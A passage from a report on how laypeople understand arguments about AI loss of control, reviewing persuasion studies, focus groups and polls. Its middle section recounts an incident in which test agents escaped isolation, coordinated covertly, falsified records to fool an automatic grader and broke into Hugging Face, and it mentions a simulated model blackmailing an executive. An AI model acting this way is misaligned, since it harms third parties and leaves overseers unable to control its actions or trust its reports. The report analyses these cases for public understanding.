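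| Group | Raised estimate | Same | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, knew a little beforehand (15 people) | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Harvard, knew a moderate amount (31) | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| Harvard, knew a great deal (32) | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Harvard, called themselves experts (10) | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| Harvard, everyone (89) | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |
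| AI Impacts, one short argument (about 500) | 20% | 65% | 15% | +1.3 |

After an hour with someone who had co-written a book on the subject, a third of the audience raised their estimates. More than twice that share, 79%, told Wilson that three minutes of reading had made them more concerned. The gap is another reason to distrust the 79% figure.

Newcomers' answers shifted most. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 512 to 1 for the 15 people who had known a little. Nine of them changed their answer, all upward, and a fair coin would land heads nine times in a row once in 512 attempts (2⁹). So the shift probably wasn't random. The ratio doesn't show whether the cause was the argument, Soares's manner, or a wish to give the answer he would like.

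Only two of the ten experts changed their views, and ten people are too few to support any conclusion. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more out of the objections, such as the one about chatbots learning from human writing. They may also have heard everything before. The passages that Field gave to AI professionals didn't clearly change their views either, although the professionals rated an excerpt by Stuart Russell the most convincing.

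Before the event, people's estimates were only weakly related to how much they knew. Afterwards, those who had known less tended to give higher estimates. This should slightly worry an explainer. Newcomers may have learned an argument the experts already knew, or they may have accepted the conclusion without hearing the doubts that experts have picked up over the years. A comprehension test could have distinguished between these explanations.

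### What happens when a message includes the objections

A two-sided message gives an argument together with the main objections to it. The Harvard event was two-sided, and so, in effect, was AI Impacts' first round, which listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 kept it the same. Many of those who lowered it said they had found the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall.

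A split as lopsided as 21 to seven would happen by chance only about once in 80 tries, so people probably did move down. It is less certain that the counterarguments were the reason, because AI Impacts compared different rounds instead of randomly assigning people to read an argument with or without them, and 40 is a small number.

At Harvard, people also heard objections, but their estimates went up. This may be because Soares could answer each objection, whereas AI Impacts' readers finished on the counterarguments. Daniel O'Keefe reviewed persuasion experiments on other subjects in 1999 and found that messages that raise and refute objections are slightly more persuasive than messages that omit them, while messages that raise objections without answering them are slightly less persuasive. But the Harvard audience differed from AI Impacts' respondents in many other ways, so this explanation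 is only a guess.

A reader of AI Impacts' post called the effect of the counterarguments embarrassing and proposed adding a reply to each one, but recognised that the replies might just push people's estimates back up. If so, people would be agreeing with whichever side they heard last, which would be a bad sign for anyone hoping to teach them. Alternatively, the objections may have been the only new information on the page, since most people have met the idea of dangerous machines in films but few have heard a careful reason to doubt it. In that case, lowering their estimates was sensible.

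If the aim is comprehension, neither raising nor lowering people's risk estimates counts as success. Suppose Denise's estimate falls from 30% to 10% after she learns how the loss-of-control argument works and hears the objection that weaker systems would probably misbehave first, while people could still stop them. She may understand the argument better than Martin, whose estimate rose from 30% to 60% because Soares looked worried. The 200-word explanation in the last section includes the same objection, so it might well lower people's estimates, judging by AI Impacts' first round.

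Leaving out the objections to keep estimates high could also backfire. In an experiment published in 1953, Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis played American high-school pupils a recording arguing that the Soviet Union would need at least five years to produce atomic bombs in large numbers. Some pupils heard only the supporting arguments, while others also heard the opposing ones, and both versions changed opinions about equally. A week later, some of the pupils heard a recording that argued the opposite. Among them, those who had first heard the one-sided version mostly lost the opinion they had gained, while those who had heard both sides mostly kept it. People who learn about AI risk will also meet sceptics, often within days, so an explainer who wants to change their opinions lastingly has a practical reason to include the objections.

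To test two-sided messages about AI risk, a researcher could randomly assign people to four groups. The first would read the argument alone, the second the argument and an objection, the third the argument, the objection and a reply, and the fourth an unrelated text. Everyone would then take the comprehension test and, separately, give a probability. The experiment would need 1,424 people, based on the 356 per group calculated earlier for detecting a ten-point difference in comprehension between two groups. The second and third groups should be better at naming an objection, and the experiment would show whether they explain the argument better or worse.

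### Whether growing confidence is a sign of understanding

The Harvard audience also became more confident in their estimates. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and the share who felt very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. Average confidence rose most, by 0.80 points, among those who had known only a little beforehand. People who raised their estimates also tended to gain confidence, though the correlation was fairly weak (0.29). Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had gained "greater clarity" and were updating their beliefs.

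That may be true of some of them. But a newcomer who couldn't follow the argument and just trusted the speaker would also give a higher estimate and be more confident in it, so the survey can't distinguish persuasion from understanding. Confidence can grow without understanding, as it seems to have done among people who watched the short chatbot videos described in the last section.

Learning more about AI risk could make a reasonable person less confident. Before a talk, a newcomer might assume that scientists have mostly settled the question. If she followed the discussion, she would learn that well-informed people disagree about whether anyone could stop a misaligned system, and that no experiment has resolved the disagreement. She should then be less certain of her estimate of the risk, whatever it is.

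Researchers could distinguish understanding from persuasion with the procedure that Rozenblit and Keil used for zips. They would ask people to explain how AI would cause the catastrophe, and to rate how confident they are that they understand it before and after explaining. People who give a good explanation and stay confident have probably understood, while those whose confidence drops sharply as they try to explain were persuaded by the talk of something they can't explain.

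### Trials that checked what people had read

Hou and colleagues came closer to testing comprehension in their 2026 experiment on human-like wording. They accepted only people who had no degree in computing and had never taken a course on AI. One hundred participants read the packet about severe risks, which contained excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and a report by Anthropic on a simulation in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. After each article they answered three questions and could not look back at the text. Ninety-seven of them got at least seven of the nine questions right.

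Of the 400 people who read about how chatbots work, 337 (84%) reached the same mark. The two groups answered different questions, so it is not certain which articles were easier. Still, lay readers seem to have little trouble following several pages about catastrophic risk.

The questions mostly tested memory, though. Readers had to recall, for example, what Hinton is known for and what Claude threatened to reveal. One question was about the meaning of "goal drift", and the correct answer, that an AI's objectives gradually shift away from their original purpose, is close to a paraphrase of the term. No question covered why an AI system might resist being switched off, or what would happen in a case the articles didn't mention. Hou and colleagues used the questions to exclude people who hadn't read carefully, and the questions are good enough for that, but a reader could answer all nine correctly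 without understanding the arguments.

Hou and colleagues didn't analyse some of the evidence about opinions from the same experiment. Their result on loss of control was inconclusive, but participants were randomly assigned articles to read, so those who read neutral articles can serve as a comparison group for those who read the warnings. All the groups began with almost the same agreement with statements about loss of control, about 3.2 on a five-point scale. Agreement then fell in every group because the second survey used more extreme statements. For instance, the first survey included a question about whether people might rely too much on AI, and the second included one about whether they might become unable to turn it off. Agreement fell to 3.07 among those who read about severe risks, to between 2.8 and 2.9 among those who read about chatbots, and to about 2.5 among those who read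 about recommendation systems, which suggest things to buy or watch.

The warnings probably made people more inclined to believe in loss of control, although this needs a proper statistical test. The chatbot articles may have had a similar but smaller effect, perhaps because one of them explained that nobody fully understands how these systems work. If so, part of the argument can affect people's opinions without any mention of catastrophe.

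Much larger trials exist, but they tested shorter messages. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which 10,800 people read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present-day harms or benefits. Experiments of this size can detect small changes in concern, but they reveal little about the effect of an explanation, because a headline has no room to describe how AI could cause a catastrophe.

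These studies also don't show how long any effect lasts. AI Impacts, Wilson, Kestin and Soares, and Hou and colleagues all took their final measurements in the same sitting as the reading or the talk. Ranney and Clark later tested what people remembered about the greenhouse effect, but nobody seems to have done the same for AI risk, so the Harvard newcomers' extra 12 points may have disappeared within days.

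## Using real incidents and stories

An argument is hard for newcomers to follow because they have to keep several unfamiliar steps in mind and see how each leads to the next. An example shows them the steps happening in order, to particular people on particular days.

Researchers who study science communication have long recommended stories. *Narrative-Based Environmental Education Improves Environmental Awareness and Environmental Attitudes in Children* summarises earlier work which found that people understand stories more easily than ordinary scientific explanations. Readers of a story work out a general rule from a specific case, rather than applying a rule to a case as they would with an argument. *Ten simple rules for scientists engaging in science communication* likewise says that stories improve comprehension among non-experts. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental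 Persuasion* (2025), which pooled many experiments, found that stories also made people see environmental dangers as riskier, whereas the effect of statistics depended more on the circumstances. None of this research was about AI.

But people also treat a story as evidence. *(Escaping) the paradox of scientific storytelling*, by Michael Dahlstrom and Dietram Scheufele, argues that we naturally give single cases a lot of weight when we judge a claim. Denise once threw out a box of hair dye because one customer got a rash, although forty others had been fine. An AI incident shows that something can happen, but it can't show how often it happens or whether something worse will follow. A listener can also misunderstand why the events in a true story happened. If Martin hears only that some AI agents attacked a company, he will assume that they hated it.

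Invented details can make a scenario easier to dismiss. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports an experiment about science funding in which people explored personalised simulations of a possible future. A wait of exactly 14 months helped participants imagine the consequences, but it also gave them a specific claim to reject. Invented stories about AI and extinction have the same weakness. If the AI in the story wipes people out with a virus in March 2031, a listener can dismiss the virus or the date and feel that he has answered the argument. A real incident is harder to dismiss in this way because its details actually happened.

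### What happened at Hugging Face

The best-documented incident so far happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main sources, both published on 26 August, are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wrote the second with a researcher from Redwood Research. The full reports run to 37 pages for OpenAI's technical account and 91 for the outside investigation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but a newcomer can follow the story without the technical parts.

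OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The test had 898 puzzles, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some puzzles were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access.

Some of the stuck agents found ways to leave messages for one another and to get onto the internet. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon found a shortcut to the answers, but they had read that the automatic marker would also check how an agent had got its answer. So they looked for ways to fool the marker, which led them to attack Hugging Face. About 700 agents joined the attack, which began in earnest on 11 July, and they obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI had never set up the check on their methods, so the attack couldn't have improved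 their marks.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. They then turned to OpenAI's own systems and continued until 19 July, when a security alert led OpenAI to begin stopping them. OpenAI connected them with the attack the next day.

People could have prevented the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, one team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't grasp how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI also had a monitoring system that it believes would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but it hadn't applied that system to these tests.

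OpenAI and METR give slightly different accounts of why the agents did it. OpenAI describes them as trying to cheat by looking up solutions, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the marker worked. An explainer can avoid taking sides by saying that the agents were trying to cheat on a test. Neither account involves malice, and a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

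### Which steps of the argument the incident illustrates

The table compares the incident with the five steps of the loss-of-control argument given near the start of this report.

| Step | What the incident illustrates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers build agents that pursue goals over long stretches of work | The agents worked for days and rarely gave up, even on impossible puzzles | The main model was for research inside OpenAI, so customers weren't paying for it |
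| 2. Training leaves an agent pursuing something unintended, and the tests miss it | OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had increased during training, which then reinforced it | The agents may have had a habit of cheating on tests rather than a lasting aim of their own. METR didn't examine the training |
| 3. The agent hides or resists, because correction would get in the way of its goal | Agents practised falsifying the records of what they had done, and about 7% of the records METR examined contained small falsifications | In the cases METR saw, they wanted to fool the automatic marker, not people |
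| 4. People cannot stop it | It took OpenAI more than a week to notice and start stopping the agents | Both companies did stop them |
| 5. People die or lose control of their future for good | Nothing | The reported damage was to computer systems and private data |

The incident therefore illustrates step 2 well, steps 1 and 3 partially, and steps 4 and 5 poorly. This is compatible with the UN panel's finding that all three of its conditions for loss of control were present, since the agents continued for several days before someone stopped them.

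Step 3 needs particular care. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chance of passing, because the results might help the others. A listener who thinks AI must have a survival instinct will find this hard to explain. Some agents declined to take part. One wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems, paused, and carried on after another agent posted "GO" on the message board.

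A sceptic can reasonably cite the incident as evidence too. The objection in the 200-word explanation was that weaker systems would misbehave first, while people could still stop them, and this is roughly what happened. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could cut the model's tendency to break into systems during the test more than a hundredfold. But people also have to spot the early signs, and OpenAI took nearly two months to understand the first ones.

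The choice of figures can make the agents sound much more or less dangerous. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, which is at most a few per cent. But most of the others never joined the message board. METR looked at 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours when the attack began, and found that more than 90% joined in. A campaigner will prefer the higher figure and a company the lower one. An explainer who has time for only one figure should say which agents it covers.

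Listeners will also ask whether the agents would have hurt someone if that had helped them to cheat. METR didn't investigate that. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI systems, which they call often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report points this out. *Confronting climate change in the age of denial* describes Dahlstrom and Scheufele's suggestion that science communicators tell stories about how scientists find things out. This would work well here, because the investigation makes a good story and shows listeners how far to trust the findings.

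### The Engagious focus groups

Advocates for AI regulation have tested how audiences respond to the incident. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of American focus groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show their moment-to-moment reactions. Engagious tested conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The script moved from everyday problems to catastrophic ones and ended with proposed rules.

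In the first round, the script said people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Engagious doesn't give a detailed reason, though it says people had seen the future dangers as conjecture, or as implausible fearmongering. This makes sense, because the warnings gave listeners no way to judge the danger for themselves, so anyone who didn't trust the three men had no other reason to believe them. The result also resembles AI Impacts' survey, in which the appeal to expert opinion did worst.

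For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and concludes that a real case had made the future dangers believable. Engagious hadn't expected to need a real case, because it had assumed that starting with people's current worries would earn enough trust to introduce the larger ones.

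The participants then began to mention films and television: *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Maximum Overdrive*, *Mission: Impossible*, *I, Robot*, *Terminator* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. The new script may have prompted this by acknowledging that AI risk sounds like "science fiction" and "Hollywood".

The groups also discussed policy. In the first round, people supported six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The list in Engagious' final script consists of:

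- government testing of AI systems for risks
- compulsory reporting of worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass their own safety laws
- more say for citizens over data centres

Conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation but preferred specific measures to the general idea of more rules. Some conservative men feared that China wouldn't restrain itself if America did, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules, or that the government could enforce them competently.

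These were small qualitative groups, and Engagious was testing advocacy messages to improve them. Its summary doesn't give the number of participants, their dial scores or the sponsor. The groups can show how some people talk about the incident, but not what share of Americans it would persuade.

The script also changed in other ways. Engagious added the remarks about Hollywood and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users didn't believe of themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Two weeks of AI news had passed as well. Any of these could have made the second audience more receptive. To isolate the effect of the incident, a researcher would have to randomly assign people to two scripts that differ only in whether they use the executives or the Hugging Face incident.

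Engagious also tested an opposing script, which it describes as full of weak arguments. The claims Engagious lists are about the benefits of AI, such as longer lives and patient tutoring for children. None disputes a step in the argument about loss of control, so as far as the summary shows, no participant heard that people had stopped the agents at Hugging Face.

The participants believed in the risk more, but there are two reasons to doubt that they understood it better. First, the future dangers in the script included people using AI to cause a catastrophe and to gain power over others. The Hugging Face incident has little to do with either, since nobody told the agents to attack. If it made all the dangers more believable, listeners were probably drawing the general lesson that AI is dangerous. Second, Engagious summarises the incident as agents "engaging in deception", which most people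 will take to mean that an AI lied to a person. Six days after the last group met, METR reported that the deception it had found was aimed at an automatic marker.

### Stories about one victim

Charities often write about a single named child because they believe donors respond more to one person than to a large number. Psychologists call this tendency the identifiable victim effect. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment, led by Tabi Ward for her honours thesis, that tested for the effect in stories about AI risk. Her team recruited 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia through Prolific. Each read one short story about a danger such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. Half the stories followed a single victim, and the others used statistics to describe the scale of the problem.

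Both kinds made readers more concerned, and the stories about individuals did so slightly more. The difference was 0.06 points on the team's scale of concern, with a margin of error almost as large. It was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.016), but it could easily be too small to matter. The team attributes about 0.04 of the 0.06 points to readers finding the stories about individuals more vivid. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary vividness separately, so readers who were worried for another reason may have rated the story as more vivid.

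The write-up contradicts itself about which stories were more vivid. According to the text, readers rated the individual stories as more vivid, but a chart caption says less vivid. A copy from August 2026 still contains both statements, uncorrected. The caption is probably wrong, because the team calculated that statistical stories lowered concern through vividness. If vivid stories worry people more, that result makes sense only if the statistical stories were less vivid. Anyone relying on the result should still check the original data.

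Replications give another reason for caution. FORRT's catalogue of repeated psychology experiments lists two failed replications from 2024. Maier and colleagues repeated *Sympathy and callousness*, a well-known 2007 study of donations, and found no identifiable victim effect, and Majumder and colleagues failed to replicate a 2005 study. *The elusive power of the individual victim* describes two more studies in which the number of victims made no significant difference to people's feelings, willingness to donate or support for a policy. Ward's result might still hold for AI, but it would be unwise to build a campaign on an effect of 0.06 points.

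The most compelling story, about the victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was also the only one set in a hypothetical future. The rest came from news reports. This is mildly encouraging for someone explaining catastrophic risk, who has to describe harm that hasn't happened yet. But a nerve agent is a case of misuse, which people already find easy to imagine. A reader commenting on *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* doubted that the result applies to existential risk from AI, because specific stories about that risk seem to backfire. That is only an impression, but it fits the problem of the 14-month wait.

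The experiment measured concern, so it doesn't show whether readers of either kind of story could have explained the danger afterwards. An explainer who does tell a victim's story should give the wider figures alongside it. *BAIT* (2026), a test of whether AI systems can spot bias in news articles, defines this type of bias as relying on one case while leaving out or playing down the overall evidence. It doesn't count a personal story that appears with that evidence.

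### Science fiction

Many people will think of a film whatever the explainer says, and some films are more useful than others. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the ship's computer, HAL, turns on the crew after finding out that two of them plan to disconnect it, which it considers a threat to the mission. This matches step 3 of the argument almost exactly. Unfortunately, HAL later says that it is afraid, so a viewer could also conclude that the system is afraid to die, which is answer A to question 2 in the sample test.

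In *Terminator 2*, the military system Skynet attacks when its operators panic and try to switch it off. This is another example of step 3, but most people remember the metal skeletons. In *I, Robot*, a computer decides it must control people in order to protect them, which shows how an instruction can have results its makers never wanted. As in the genie story, though, the fault lies in the wording of the instruction and not in training. *Maximum Overdrive* doesn't help explain AI risk, because its lorries and vending machines become murderous through the effect of a comet.

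A film is a good way to start a conversation, provided the explainer asks which part of it the listener has in mind. If someone mentions HAL, she can say, "Yes, except that a real AI could resist being shut down without being afraid." If someone mentions the Terminator, she can ask why Skynet attacked. Many won't remember that people were trying to shut it down, and an AI's reason to resist shutdown is a step in the argument for catastrophic risk.

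Films also make people look for the wrong danger. *AI Claims Its First Casualty*, from the bioethics centre CBHD, argues that the harms AI may already have caused look nothing like the ones in films. Its example is a lawsuit that a mother brought against a chatbot company after the death of her 14-year-old son. The Hugging Face incident also involved no robots, only agents writing code and messages, and the people in charge didn't notice for days.

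Engagious tells its clients that the incident was science fiction becoming reality. The line is memorable, but it prompts listeners to imagine the rest of the plot, which in most of these films is a war. An explainer who mentions films should immediately say how the real incident ended.

### How to use an incident fairly

Incidents like this will keep happening, and an explainer will usually hear about them from headlines first. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks an investigation should establish, including which models took part, under what conditions, which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people and whether they would have done worse. A short account can't answer all of these, but an explainer can still use the list to find out what she doesn't know. She can then build the account as follows:

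1. Say what happened, with the date and the source, and include the mistakes that people made.
2. Say what didn't happen, and what nobody has established.
3. Say which step of the argument the incident supports and what conclusion she is drawing from it, then give another conclusion that a reasonable person might draw.
4. Correct the account when the facts change, and say when she changed it.

The third point is the easiest to forget, because the conclusion can feel like part of the facts. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot", and possibly the last one, which the essay labels as a personal opinion. A commenter suggested a simpler reading, that the agents were just trying very hard to finish their task and found that talking to each other and hiding information helped. Both readings could be true, but only the first includes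 a prediction.

The fourth point matters because early accounts are often wrong. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach notes that OpenAI revised its own account, for instance to say that its Astra model wasn't involved. He accepts revisions as long as they are dated, and he warns that plain language can make an inaccurate report easier to read without making it accurate.

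Here is an account of the incident that follows the procedure:

> In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could break into software, and some of the puzzles were impossible. Agents that were stuck got round the barriers between them. About 700 of them then broke into another company, Hugging Face, while looking for a way to cheat on the test, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI had missed warning signs for weeks. The agents got hold of some private data, but there were no reports of anyone getting hurt. Hugging Face shut them out after about two days, and OpenAI began stopping them six days later. The investigators found agents trying to fool the test's automatic marker, but not people. They didn't look into whether the agents would have done anything worse. I think this shows that training can produce a system that goes to great lengths to do something its makers didn't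 want. Some researchers expect more capable systems to do the same where people can't stop them. Others point out that people did stop these agents and can learn from what happened.

Studying many incidents gives a much better idea of what usually goes wrong than a single incident does. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann used many reports from the AI Incident Database to identify six ways AI causes harm. Those reports cover harms that have already happened, so they can't show how likely a catastrophe is.

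To check whether listeners have understood the mechanism, the explainer needs to ask about a case that doesn't resemble the story. The question about the port is too easy, because anyone who remembers that the agents falsified their records will suggest editing the log. She might instead describe a care home that rewards an AI system for each night when residents rarely call the nurse. Martin, who remembers the break-in, expects the system to hack the hospital. Denise, who has understood the mechanism, thinks it would turn down the call bells, and she'd want someone to walk round at two in the morning to check.

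## Opening with extinction or with everyday harms

Someone explaining to Denise how people might lose control of AI could begin with human extinction, since that is where the argument ends up. Or they could begin with something Denise already worries about, such as her nephew's lost work as an illustrator, and get to catastrophe later, as Engagious' script did. Some critics object to any talk of extinction because they think it distracts people from the harm AI is already doing.

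### Why extinction might put people off

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* for beginning with everyday harms. They want the public to press for AI regulation. They point out that three years of prominent warnings about extinction hadn't produced a mass movement, which they blame on human psychology.

One argument against opening with extinction is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people anxious, and they respond by dismissing the message and holding on to what they already believe. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* might therefore catch people's attention and then lose it. However, the evidence for the theory is disputed. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), by Klein and colleagues, 21 laboratories repeated a classic experiment on reminders of death and didn't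 find the effect, though supporters of the theory dispute the analysis. People also readily name deadly things when asked what they fear. In Chapman University's latest survey of American fears, another world war came second, behind corrupt officials, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026).

People also underestimate exponential growth, even if they are highly educated and know about the bias. Suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a person one hour, and that length doubles every four months. After three years, or nine doublings, it can do tasks that take 512 hours, about three months of full-time work. Someone who expects the length to grow by an hour every four months would guess ten hours. This could easily make a forecast of rapid progress sound absurd, though nobody knows how long such a trend will last. The bias affects when a listener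 expects dangerous AI to arrive, but it needn't stop them from following how the AI would do harm, because no step in the loss-of-control argument depends on a rate of growth.

The last problem is that people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion, but Trippenbach and colleagues note that millions of people could still remember the bombed cities of the Second World War. This is their most useful point for an explainer, who can supply the missing connection herself. Denise understood rivalry between AI companies as soon as she thought of salons and allergy tests. Still, a fear can be strong without being personal. Marketplace reports that in the Chapman survey, AI harming the political process ranked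 third and AI hurting the economy seventh, well above AI replacing people at work.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of these effects in messages about AI. They did, however, test some messages.

### How the message test worked

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans a selection from 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They wanted to know which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

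The study used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. In this small example with invented numbers, ten people each see the same four messages once. A message's score is the number of people who picked it as most compelling, minus the number who picked it as least compelling, divided by the number of times it appeared.

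| Message about | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | (5 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.4 |
| Children | 3 | 1 | (3 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.2 |
| Weapons | 1 | 3 | (1 − 3) ÷ 10 = −0.2 |
| Extinction | 1 | 5 | (1 − 5) ÷ 10 = −0.4 |

Researchers often use a more elaborate statistical model, but the idea is the same. The advantage over ordinary ratings is that nobody can give every message five out of five. In the real test, each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the ranking doesn't depend on just a few answers.

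Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by the three about children, which scored about the same as one another. Messages about existential risk scored lowest, ranking last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Everyday harms weren't always more persuasive than catastrophes, though. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic risk, did moderately well, while those about inequality, an everyday harm, more often came out as least persuasive. The result also makes the explanation about death less convincing, because a weapon of mass destruction could kill the reader too, and when people in focus groups talked about children, they kept mentioning teenagers who had died by suicide.

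Three messages are also a small sample of what one could say about a theme. The mental health theme did badly largely because of one line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, and without it the theme's average was about zero. Different extinction messages might have done better, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than style.

### What a low rank doesn't show

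A MaxDiff test only compares messages with one another, so it can't show how much any of them would move people. The scores in the small table necessarily add up to zero, so some message must score below zero even if all of them are excellent.

Suppose Denise would probably sign a petition after reading any of the four messages, and Martin wouldn't sign after reading any of them. If both say the message about jobs is the most compelling and the one about extinction is the least, a campaigner who saw only those answers couldn't tell that the extinction message would probably get Denise to sign, or that the jobs message wouldn't get Martin to.

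Ratings can show that many people are concerned about a risk even when it ranks low. When YouGov asked Americans about technology in general, 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race, though far more, 79%, were concerned about its effect on children's development. Wilson's pilot also suggests that a message about superhuman AI can have some effect. After reading the story of the eight-year-old with a trillion-dollar company, 52% of readers said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks. As described earlier, a weakness of this figure is that Wilson asked people to judge their own change of mind.

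People also may not do what they say they would. Jobs topped the ranking, but people in the focus groups rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action. They often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

The test also didn't measure comprehension, because nobody had to explain anything. Someone may choose a message about jobs because they already understood the idea. That is a good reason to put the message on a campaign poster, but it doesn't show that the poster would teach them how AI could cause a catastrophe.

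### Whether concern was growing

Trippenbach and colleagues also wrote that there was "no strong evidence for growing public concern about widespread existential risks". This was a fair summary of the polls at the time. YouGov polled 20,810 American adults in April 2023, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The figure was 43% that November (YouGov, 2023) and had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024, as MarketingProfs reported. It then rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June (YouGov, 2025), which only returned it to its level of late 2023.

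The claim then became outdated for about half of the political spectrum. By September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives had barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. A commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* noted that YouGov's question doesn't make clear whether people should allow for how unlikely they think extinction is. This ambiguity makes each percentage hard to interpret, but it shouldn't affect the trend much, since it was there every time.

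This doesn't show that warnings about extinction persuaded the liberals. AI agents had broken into Hugging Face that July, and American politics had changed a good deal since 2023. A rise in general unease about AI is a less likely cause. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the same as in 2023, though that survey came before the break-in.

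Trippenbach and colleagues' claim that AI has low salience is better supported. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken in May and June 2026. In that poll, 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely and didn't name AI, which leaves about two percentage points of the 27 who did. So roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction gave AI priority, hardly more than among voters overall. Jain's title is a little unfair to the quarter who didn't name AI, because someone can care about extinction and still worry more about the rent. Still, it is clear that people who come to believe in the danger may not act on it.

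### Whether extinction stories distract people

*Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had similarly worried that stories about superintelligence might draw attention away from more pressing problems. Critics add that this distraction suits technology companies, which would presumably rather discuss a hypothetical machine than faults in their current products.

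*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether talk of extinction has the effects that critics attribute to it. For example, investment in AI and fear of extinction both grew after ChatGPT appeared, so ChatGPT may have caused both. The paper accepts that a warning could distract people if it is very abstract, deals only with AI systems that don't exist yet and explicitly plays down present harms. Someone explaining the risk can avoid all three.

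Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings about extinction distract individual readers. They ran experiments in February (3,000 people), May (3,000) and June 2024 (4,800). All participants were American except for 1,500 Britons in the May experiment. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, each with a short introduction. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

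Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how significant they would be. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, meaning they recorded their predictions before collecting the data. If all 69 were false, about three would still pass the usual 5% test by luck (69 × 0.05 = 3.45), so the researchers adjusted their p-values. The table shows how the ratings of people who read the existential-risk headlines differed from those of people who read nothing.

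| What people rated | Experiment | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
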